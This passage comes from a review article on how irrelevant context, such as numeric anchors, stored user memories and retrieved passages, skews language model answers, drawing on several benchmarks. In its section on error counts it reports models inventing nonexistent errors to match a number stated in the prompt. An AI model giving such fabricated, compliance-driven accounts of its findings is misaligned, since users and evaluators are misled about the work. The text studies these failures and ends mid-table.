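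Post-training also seems to matter, though not in a consistent direction. Instruction tuning strengthened the pull of both low and high anchors in Qwen, but in Llama it strengthened the pull of low anchors and weakened that of high ones. An earlier behavioural study by Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that susceptibility depends more on confidence than on knowledge. According to Owusu and colleagues' summary, a confidently wrong model can resist an anchor, while an accurate model with low confidence remains susceptible.

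### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose tested the role of knowledge more directly with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. The anchoring part tests only gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Half of the questions are about general knowledge, and the other half are about commodities that Bose invented, whose answers could not be in any training data.

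Bose also announced a study of anchoring bias in some prompts and presented the same task as routine estimation in others. Some prompts gave the model a personality, either warm and cooperative or skeptical and independent-minded. Each combination produced 150 to 160 usable answers.

On general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six combinations of label and personality. The model gave the answer it knew, regardless of the anchor. On invented quantities, the index ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, meaning the model more or less repeated the anchor. In 3% to 4% of these cases, it rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger.

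Announcing the study in the prompt had little effect. With no personality assigned, it raised the index on invented quantities from 0.95 to 1.01. The model was therefore probably not reproducing the results of an experiment described in its training data. It may have done so in the benchmark's conformity test, where gpt-oss-120B never agreed with a unanimous group's obvious error until the prompt named the experiment, and then agreed 83% of the time.

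Bose points out that an index near 1, though about twice the human figure, may not reflect an extreme bias. If the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, and using it as the estimate is arguably rational. On this reading, the main difference is that people who know something about a quantity still let an anchor move their estimates part of the way, while the model shows no such partial shift.

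### How much weight an anchor deserves

Some algebra shows why these results can't settle the matter. Let *m* be the estimate a model would give without an anchor and *s* its typical error. Let *a* be the anchor and *v* the typical error of whatever source the anchor came from. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve and are independent, Bayes' rule gives

estimate = (1 − w) × m + w × a, where w = s² ÷ (s² + v²)

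Replacing a low anchor with a high one moves this estimate by *w* times the distance between the anchors, so *w* is the anchoring index that a perfect reasoner would show. Suppose the source is typically wrong by 100 units. A perfect reasoner's index should then be 0.01 if its own estimate is typically wrong by 10 units, 0.50 if it is typically wrong by 100, and 0.99 if it is typically wrong by 1,000. A perfect reasoner could therefore produce both of gpt-oss-120B's results and the human baseline, provided that the anchor came from an informative source.

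A roulette wheel's number has no connection with the answer, so the correct index is 0 no matter how little the reasoner knows. The slot-machine results are therefore better evidence of salience bias than Lou and Sun's much larger effects.

Bose suggests testing quantities that the model knows to varying degrees, but has not yet run the test. The experiment would also have to vary the anchor's source, because a biased model and a sensible one might both rely more on the anchor when they know less. Each anchor would appear once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference. A model that only draws inferences from the anchor would follow the reference more closely the less it knew, and would always ignore the generator. A biased model would follow the generator too. The most informative questions would be those where the model has a rough idea of the answer,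 because moving towards a random number would make its estimate worse, whereas a model that knows nothing about the answer can repeat a random number and do no worse than with any other guess.

The variation in a model's answers when the prompt contains no anchor may be a poor measure of its knowledge. Lou and Sun found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave exactly the same forecast 30 times in a row, even for events that nobody could predict with certainty.

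Jhang (2026) built the half of this experiment that varies the source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* mainly tests whether asking for several estimates at once reduces bias, in models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It uses 50 factual questions, with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low. The same numbers are presented either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source, and Jhang subtracts the index for the generator from the index for the reliable source. A large difference would mean that the model takes account of where a number comes from. A difference of zero would be ambiguous, since Jhang notes that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both numbers. Sorting the questions by how well each model knows the answer would remove much of this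 ambiguity.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero to above 1.0 across these versions. A researcher who ran only a few of them could have used a defensible design and reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

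Vaccaro uses this to argue for registering experiments in advance, and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. The range shouldn't count as evidence against anchoring. Each version uses a single question, and Bose's results suggest that the index should differ enormously between a question the model can answer and one it can't. The two outlier rules also apply to the same answers, so there are only 1,215 sets of data. And the extremes of so many results would be far apart even if most of the results were close together. The exercise does show that one index, such as GPT-4's 0.45, can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

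Findings on whether reasoning reduces anchoring also vary with study design. According to Jhang's survey of earlier work, Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models that negotiated prices. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did not find that reasoning helped. It tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 managerial decisions, five for each of six biases. Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as it does in people. Across all six biases, reasoning models were slightly more biased than comparable models without reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance.

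The models in Kraishan's study reasoned only briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 reasoning tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 whatever the limit. The study is therefore fair evidence that brief reasoning doesn't remove anchoring, but weak evidence about long reasoning.

### Model judges that see an earlier score

Companies increasingly use one language model to grade the output of another. If a text fails, the system sends it back for revision and grades it again, and the earlier score may still be in the judge's context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that score affects the new grade. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The text was the same in every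 condition, and the researchers had drawn the prior score at random from the failing range.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
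| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, by margins unlikely to be due to the choice of texts. The pass rate rose only for Llama-3.1-8B, and that rise may well be chance.

It's less clear that this is anchoring. In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's score usually began with a 5 when the prompt contained no prior score, but almost always began with a 4 when it did, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. An anchor of 1.0 should lower the score more than an anchor of 3.9, so the judge may have been responding to being told that the text had failed before. Just calling the text a revision lowered its average score from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full set of details lowered it to 4.36. On a summarization task, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, as anchoring predicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge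 that they didn't include a version with an irrelevant number in the same place, which would help to separate the two explanations. They also didn't test high prior scores, which might have raised the new scores.

For someone who uses one model to check another's labels, the reviewer's loss of independence may matter more than its cause. Kapetanovic and colleagues also examined 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. A small Llama model had sorted the messages into three categories, and people had supplied the correct labels. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 messages that the small model had got wrong, it corrected 21.6% of them if it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% if it did. When the researchers attached false labels to the 219 messages that the small model had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

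It may have been reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the earlier label some weight, because it was no more accurate than the small model that produced the label. Across the two groups, GPT-4.1 was right about 49% of the time on its own, and the small model about 50%. But the experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measures how much deference lowers accuracy when the label is wrong, not how much it raises accuracy when the label is right. A company that pays for a second check presumably wants the second reviewer's errors to be independent of the first's, and showing the second reviewer the first verdict makes them dependent.

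### Error counts that follow the prompt

People often tell a model how many problems to look for. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven marked language errors, and told them "This text has exactly N errors—find them". The stated number was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low.

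The four-error difference between these prompts moved counts by an average of 3.74 errors for GPT-4o, 3.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.29 for GPT-5.4, or 82% to 94% of the difference. Counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by only about 0.2 and 0.1. These two models also reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang doesn't treat their stability as resistance to the number.

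A model may have to invent errors or leave out real ones to match the stated count. One passage contained four errors. When asked only whether the text had errors, GPT-4o found one, "theirselves" for "themselves". When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Another passage also contained four errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when the prompt gave no number and two when it gave a low number.

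Yang uses "anchoring" only to describe the behaviour, because following instructions would produce the same result. The prompt states the number as a fact, and the number bears directly on the question, so it is closer to a false statement that the model accepts than to an irrelevant detail given too much weight. Either way, the user gets a wrong list of errors. The same risk applies to document review and code audits whenever the person asking includes an expected number in the request.

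Even a correct number in the prompt can mislead whoever is evaluating the model. When Yang's prompts stated the true number of errors, the models' counts agreed much better with the annotators' counts, but the models became only slightly better at finding the errors. GPT-5.4's score for agreement on the count rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, while its score for matching the annotators' corrections stayed at about 0.20.

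## Tests with personal details and stored memories

Researchers can measure an anchor's effect by how far it moves an estimate, but a personal detail such as a favourite colour can change an answer in ways that have no obvious scale, so they have had to find other measures. The subject matters more now that the major assistants store details about their users and add them to the context of later conversations.

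### Semantic leakage

GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt draws the answer towards related words without good reason. When the prompt said a man liked koalas, GPT-4o gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. Leakage also happened with idioms. When a prompt said a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and hurt part of her body a day later, GPT-4o answered that she had hurt her ankle.

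Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control, such as "He works as a", that left out the detail. They gave both versions to 13 models from the GPT and Llama families, with repeated runs at several levels of randomness. Software scored how close in meaning each answer was to the detail (here, "yellow"). A pair counts as 1 if the answer to the full prompt is closer, 0 if the control's is, and 0.5 if they tie. The leak rate is the average as a percentage, which should be 50% if the detail has no effect.

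GPT-4o's leak rate was 70.4%, 76.9% or 85.0%, depending on which of three similarity measures the software used. All 13 models scored above 60% on every measure. But a leak rate of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the answers leaked. If a share *f* of the answers leak and the rest fall evenly on either side, then

leak rate = f + (1 − f) ÷ 2

On that assumption, GPT-4o's three scores imply that about 41%, 54% or 70% of its answers leaked. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so an answer only slightly closer to "yellow" counts as much as one that mentions a school bus.

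Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study made the same comparisons for two of the models. Based on their judgments, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a leak rate of 66.7%, a little below the software's 71% to 77%. In the Llama family, the versions trained to follow instructions leaked more than the untuned ones. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones, but they haven't tested this.

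Some of these results may not be mistakes. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection than natural text would contain, but their 50% baseline assumes no connection. Someone who writes "He likes yellow" before naming a man's job may well have a link in mind, as Grice's maxim would predict, and nobody asked people to complete the same sentences. When GPT-4o wrote a story about a child named Coral, it set the story by the sea, which a human author might also do. Other cases are harder to defend. When a user asked for a recipe because they wanted to use a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, although a pan's colour has no bearing on what it can cook. Similarly, in a prompt saying that a speaker got cold feet, the phrase is an idiom and doesn't refer to the speaker's feet.

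### Household objects and political opinions

The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire that asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements, such as "All authority should be questioned". It turns the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement and asked for an opinion in free text. The articles were about six household objects, six kinds of music and six American presidents. They used ten wordings of the question and four ways of pressing the model to take a side, which gave 62 × 10 × 4 = 2,480 answers for each paragraph.

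The paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.19 points to the right. The paragraphs about bottles, cups and plates each moved it by about 1 point. The paragraph about Donald Trump moved it 5.25 points to the right, and the one about Barack Obama moved it 1.58 points to the left. D'Avenia and Basile note that the test's website placed Trump and Hillary Clinton only about 1 point apart on the economic axis in 2016.

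All six objects moved the score to the right, though the shifts for sinks and chairs could be chance, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to tables. It may come from putting an encyclopedia entry about a dull object before a political question. Not every paragraph has the effect, since those about jazz, reggae and hip-hop moved the economic score by less than 0.2 points. But with only one paragraph per subject, the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the wording. In some answers the model also misunderstood the task and spoke as if it were the object, explaining that as a sink it had no beliefs about morality.

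The main results also come from a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model modified to stop it refusing requests. D'Avenia and Basile used it because the ordinary version took no clear position in about 35% of its answers. The objects had little effect on two versions of a similar-sized Mistral model. The study shows that irrelevant text can shift a small model's stated politics, but not whether it can shift a large model's.

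### How a remark reaches later conversations

In these experiments, the irrelevant detail was in the same prompt as the question. An assistant with memory can also bring in irrelevant details from a conversation months earlier.

A conversation doesn't change the language model itself, so assistants store memories as text. Software extracts statements such as "The user is vegetarian" from a conversation and saves them. Some systems later search the saved statements and add to the prompt those that resemble the new message, much as RAG does with documents. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), commercial assistants increasingly skip this search and put all the saved statements in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

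Either way, a single remark can affect many answers. If an assistant had saved the washing-machine owner's visit to the museum of steam pumps, the visit could be in the context of every later question about plumbing, heating or holidays. The owner would be even less likely to notice its effect, because none of those messages would mention it.

ChatGPT's first memory feature saved notes that the user could read and delete. In April 2025, OpenAI added a feature that draws on all of a user's past chats. In June 2026, it extended what it calls "dreaming", a background process that builds memory from many conversations without the user asking it to remember anything. Users can review a summary of this memory. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* (2026), the older saved notes often went out of date and could contradict one another.

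In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described an early problem with the April 2025 feature. He writes that he gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog on some gravel and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large sign he hadn't asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

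A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, because the model can give a plausible reason even when it isn't the real one. Willison doesn't report repeating the request with memory turned off, which would have been the proper paired test. But he later got ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which described him as living in Half Moon Bay and being especially fond of pelicans. His request contained no place name, so the memory is by far the most likely source of the sign.

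Willison also complained that he had to rerun a test because of ChatGPT's memory. He had asked it to guess where an ambiguous photograph was taken, then realized it could tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay. Relying on that information would not have been overweighting it, because a user's home town is good evidence about where their photos were taken. Willison didn't want ChatGPT to have the information because he was testing what it could work out from the picture.

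Other users have noticed that models bring up old details for too long. In a remark quoted by the blogger mdcramer, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy complained that a single question from two months earlier can keep coming up as if it were a deep interest of his. Such reports show that the problem occurs in products people use, but not how often, because people mostly write about the strange answers.

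### Answers with and without a memory system

Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant brings a user's stored details into an answer that doesn't call for them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 1,700 items and 20 users, whose histories come from a public collection of long conversations. Just over half of the items test whether a model keeps repeating itself, and about a quarter test sycophancy. The remaining 418 concern irrelevance. In 318 of these, the question is unrelated to anything the system has stored about the user. The other 100 are "baiting" questions, which seem related to the user's interests but aren't.

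Hu and colleagues compared five set-ups: no memory, simple retrieval of past conversation (RAG), and three more elaborate memory systems called Mem0, MemU and MEMOS. Another language model graded each answer for whether it avoided unnecessary personal references, with 100 as the best score. These are the results for the wholly irrelevant items:

| Model | No memory | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MEMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
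| GPT-4o-mini | 99.94 | 77.61 | 48.15 | 37.97 | 42.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.56 | 68.99 | 32.47 | 25.67 | 30.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.94 | 72.96 | 32.21 | 27.30 | 25.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.00 | 70.94 | 38.29 | 26.87 | 33.72 |

The scores in the first column are nearly perfect because a model with no information about the user has no personal details to bring in. The drop from 99.94 to 37.97 therefore doesn't show that memory damaged an ability the model had before. Comparing the memory systems is more informative, since they all give the model personal details it could misuse. MemU and MEMOS, which condense conversations into summaries or structured profiles, did far worse than simple retrieval on all four models.

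Some of the blame belongs to the search step. Hu and colleagues found that the systems fetched many memories even for wholly unrelated questions, although most of what they fetched bore little resemblance to the question. The model then had to ignore text that the software had chosen for it. (Hu and colleagues also measured how much attention the models paid to this text, which belongs with the evidence from inside models.)

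On the baiting questions, GPT-4o-mini with simple retrieval scored 59.00, almost 19 points lower than on the wholly irrelevant ones. This fits the arithmetic results, where sentences on the problem's topic did more harm than off-topic ones. The gap mostly disappeared with the more elaborate systems because they already scored so low on the irrelevant questions.

### Failure rates in 18 models

*PersistBench* tests the simpler design, with every memory in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 "cross-domain" items, each pairing a question with 4 to 16 statements about a user. Some of the statements come from another part of the user's life and aren't needed for the answer. A health question, for example, might come with memories of the user's schooling. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of memory, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure.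 Another 100 items asked questions that a model could answer well only by using the memories.

| Model | Used irrelevant memories (% of items) | Failed to use helpful ones fully (% of items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 38.0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 49.5 | 10 |
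| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.0 | 12 |

The median failure rate on the cross-domain items was 53% across all 18 models. Users should expect a lower rate, because two features of the design raise it.

Each model answered every item three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the item. If every answer had the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of failing an item would be

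1 − (1 − p)³

A *p* of only about 22% then gives an item failure rate of 53%. If some items are much harder than others, the failure rate for a single answer would be higher than 22%, but it can't exceed 53%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also searched for items that would cause failures. A program repeatedly rewrote each question and its memories, kept the versions that most often made three models fail, and then tested the most effective ones on three other models. People reviewed the results for realism. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the items, like the hard negatives in NoisyBench, are little help in estimating how often models fail on ordinary questions. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly reassigned the memory lists to different questions, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level. The models were much more likely to use a memory that shared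 a theme or a phrase with the question.

The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than their failure rates, since all the models were tested on the same items. Six people who compared answers from eight of the models ranked those eight in much the same order as the judge model did. Neither size nor reasoning explains the ranking. The reasoning version of Kimi-K2 failed less often than the ordinary one (49.5% against 61.5%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed more often (91% against 76%).

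### Full histories and summaries in newer models

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested more recent models on 200 simulated users, whose histories they built from anonymized records of activity on Meta's social networks. One task asks general questions that don't call for personalization and scores the answers for restraint. Scores ranged from 74.9 to 87.3 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest. These scores aren't comparable with those in *OP-Bench* because the questions and grading differ. Claude had an advantage because it worked as an agent that searched the user's files and could leave them unopened.

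When GPT-5.5 had the user's entire history in its context, roughly 350,000 tokens per question, it scored 85.2 for restraint. With only a short summary of that history, it made more unwanted personal references and scored 77.9. Across three restraint tasks combined, the summary lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 4 points but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's by at least 10. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats everything in an organized profile as important, while Gemini reacts more strongly to the raw events.

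They tested part of this explanation by adding 40 of the user's posts to the summary. When the posts concerned sensitive events such as a divorce or an illness, the restraint score fell by 5.5 points for Gemini and 2.5 for GPT-5.5. Adding 40 ordinary posts changed neither score by more than half a point. This control is better than those in most studies of memory because the number of added posts was the same and only their content differed. Models seem to bring up striking events more readily than dull ones, which is close to what salience means in psychology.

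### Working out what the user wants

All these tests need someone to decide in advance which memories are irrelevant. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, try to say what that decision consists of. Their benchmark, RPEval, treats it as an inference about what the user intends:

P(intent | message, memory) ∝ P(message | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

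The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability that the user wants a particular thing, given the information the system has about them. The term before it is the probability that a user who wanted that thing would phrase the request this way.

Suppose a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The last term may be higher for drums, because this user often wants them. But wanting drums to fall asleep to is unusual, so a user who did would probably have said so, and a message that doesn't mention drums is unlikely to come from someone who wants them. It is better to infer that the user wants something quiet. Grice's maxims apply in a new way here, because the evidence is what the user did not mention.

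In the simplest version of the test, a model sees one preference and one request and chooses among three labels. "Ignore" means the preference should play no part in the answer, "Support" means it should contribute to a more general answer, and "Dominate" means it should determine the answer. When the right label was "Ignore", people chose it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 chose it 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Guessing at random would give 33%, so GPT-5's result reflects a consistent tendency to treat the preference as relevant. When the right label was "Dominate", GPT-5 chose it 82% of the time.

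Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. They tested only four models, which is too few to establish this, and the smallest had the lowest score. The test also has models classify a preference instead of answering the user. A model might label a love of drums as "Support" and then recommend rain sounds.

### Who decides, and what ignoring a detail costs

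The definition of irrelevance used for the washing machine works because the pump has either failed or not. Many requests to an assistant don't depend on a fact like this. A picture of a dog in a pelican costume has no correct background, and another user might have been delighted with the sign. For these requests, a detail is irrelevant if the user doesn't want it there, which only the user can judge.

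None of these benchmarks could ask users what they would like, because the users are invented or pieced together from other people's data. Language models and hired or volunteer reviewers decided for them. They often agreed with one another. Two annotators in Feng and colleagues' study gave the same label about 92% of the time before any discussion. But agreement between strangers shows what most people would expect, not what a particular user would like, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no perfectly objective standard exists.

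There is still a good argument for models to use memories with restraint by default. When software retrieves a user's remark from March, Grice's maxim gives the model no reason to treat it as a hint, just as with a patient record that a program pasted in. The best counterargument is that the system selected the memory for this question, so a model might reasonably assume that it matters. But the systems in *OP-Bench* fetched so many unrelated memories that this assumption would usually be wrong.

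However, a model that ignores irrelevant memories can also neglect helpful ones, as the second column of the *PersistBench* results shows. GPT-4o rarely used an irrelevant memory, but it also failed to make full use of the helpful ones in 53% of the items that needed them. Some of its restraint was probably just a tendency to ignore memory. Gemini 3 Pro tended to use memories whether or not they were relevant. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both measures, so a model can avoid both faults. Over all 18 models, the two failure rates were only weakly related. *OP-Bench* also found a partial trade-off between recall and restraint. With GPT-4o-mini, MEMOS had by far the best score on a separate test of recalling facts about users (77.9, against 48.7 for simple retrieval) and one of the worst for restraint, while Mem0 did badly on both.

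How much restraint is right depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the user would want a detail taken into account, *B* the harm of leaving it out if they would, and *C* the harm of bringing it in if they wouldn't. Using the detail is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If forgetting a detail is as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should use the detail only when the user probably wants it. If forgetting a nut allergy is 100 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should take the allergy into account whenever the chance that the user wants this is above about 1%. A benchmark that counts every unnecessary mention as one failure penalizes a needless mention of the allergy as much as a needless mention of the pelicans.

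This trade-off applies to what an answer includes, not to its estimates. No user benefits when a museum visit raises the model's estimate of the probability that a pump has failed. But the irrelevance tests in these benchmarks mainly look for personal details in the answer's text. A judge who reads only the answer would mark down one that mentions the museum but gives the right probability, and would pass one that leaves the museum out but gives the wrong probability.

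## Tests with irrelevant documents supplied by a search system

RAG systems, like many memory systems, search for text that resembles the user's message and return the closest matches even if none contains the answer. The irrelevant documents a model receives in practice therefore tend to look relevant, unlike a sentence about somebody's shoe size.

### One question and three kinds of passage

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, describe a common method of search. A neural network turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

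similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The documents with the highest totals go into the context. Nothing in this sum checks whether a document contains the answer.

One test question is "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", about a spaceship in *Star Wars*. The useful passage says Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. Two random passages are included, one about the novelist Richard Yates and one about the version history of Android. Two hard negatives are about the ship. One says Solo and his companion Chewbacca had lost it to thieves and got it back, and the other says its ownership has changed several times. A person can dismiss the passage about Yates at a glance, but has to read the hard negatives to see that they don't help.

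Llama 2 7B wrongly answered "Han Solo" when the context contained only the useful passage, and again when it also contained the hard negatives. With the random passages instead of the hard negatives, it correctly answered "Lando Calrissian". The hard negatives therefore didn't cause the mistake, and it's unclear why the model got the answer right with the random passages.

### Random passages that seemed to help

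The same pattern appeared across 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Cuconasu and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and gave four small models the useful passage along with a varying number of others. These are Llama 2's scores, in percent:

| Passages added | Hard negatives, useful passage next to the question | Random, useful passage next to the question | Random, useful passage farthest from the question |
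|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 31.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 | 34.7 |

Hard negatives always lowered the score. Random passages lowered it a lot when the useful passage was far from the question, but adding 14 of them raised it slightly when the useful passage was close. Another small model, MPT, improved wherever the useful passage was, while Falcon didn't improve at all in this test. The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 35%, comes from adding random passages to the results of a real search, which raised the share of questions answered correctly from 18.7% to 25.3%.

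Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and found that the random passages seem to have helped by compensating for a fault in the set-up. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The software cut off every reply after 15 tokens and left out the formatting that normally goes around a user's message to a chat model. Under these conditions, the newer Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with only the useful passage and 68.7% with 12 random ones added. With only the useful passage, most of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores. These became less common as the prompt grew longer.

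Mazuryk and colleagues then used the normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the "NO-RES" instruction. All five models they tested now scored between 81% and 87% with only the useful passage, and adding 14 random passages lowered their scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different wording of the instruction, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B to a loss of 5 points for Llama 2. Random passages therefore seem to be nearly harmless in this task, but there's little reason to add them on purpose. The improved prompts always had the useful passage next to the question, so these results can't explain Llama 2's large losses when that passage was far away. They also didn't try the improved prompts with hard negatives, so it's unclear how much of the harm in the first column of the table came from the same faults in the original prompts.

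### Scoring how distracting a passage is

Calling a passage either random or a hard negative hides large differences between hard negatives. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give each irrelevant passage a score instead. They show a model the question and that one passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to do so:

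distracting effect = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage)

A passage scores close to 0 if the model recognizes it as useless, and close to 1 if the model almost always answers when given it. However, a model might ignore the instruction and answer correctly from its training, which the measure would wrongly count as distraction. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, reasoning that this would raise all their scores alike.

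They collected some passages by search and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others of four types:

- Related-topic passages discuss the subject without giving an answer. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth, one gives his son's birthday.
- Hypothetical passages describe a situation in which the answer would be different.
- Negation passages mention a wrong answer and deny it.
- Modal passages offer a wrong answer as something uncertain.

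On average, modal passages were the most distracting of the four types and related-topic passages the least. In one example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again" and given a passage with the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. When the next passage said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model gave that film. When the next passage was about other Willie Nelson songs in films, it answered correctly. A passage seems to distract more by containing a plausible answer than by sharing the question's subject. But a passage that proposes a wrong answer isn't purely irrelevant, so the results for modal passages partly measure how readily models accept suggested answers.

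Ordinary search produced passages at least as distracting as these. Irrelevant passages near the top of the results had higher distraction scores than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each result and reorders the list, raised the scores of the irrelevant passages in the top five. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that stronger retrievers return more distracting irrelevant passages, as earlier research had found. This happens because an irrelevant passage has to look very relevant to get past a good search system. The comparison covers only irrelevant passages, and a better system also finds more useful ones, so these results don't justify using a worse system.

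The most direct evidence of harm comes from a study that added one distractor to a prompt already containing the useful passage. Distractors scoring below 0.2 lowered the seven models' accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Those scoring above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points, with the smallest drop for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. Both this study and Mazuryk and colleagues' tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the same collection. Its accuracy fell by 8.7 points with one highly distracting passage and by 0.2 points with 14 random ones. The studies used different prompts and placed the useful passage differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

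### Changed answers and lost confidence

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, tested relatedness differently. They recorded a model's own answer to a question, such as New York for the birthplace of the basketball player Julius Erving. They then added a passage and offered three choices: the original answer, a wrong answer mentioned in the passage, and "I'm not sure". In the Erving example, the wrong answer was Baltimore. The unrelated passage was about a man called Bonaparte who lived in Baltimore, and the related one said that Erving had once played a memorable game there. An intermediate version put a paragraph about Erving next to a paragraph about Baltimore.

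The paper reports how often models switched to the wrong answer and how often they were unsure. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share of answers that stayed the same:

| Model | Passage | Kept its answer | Switched | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
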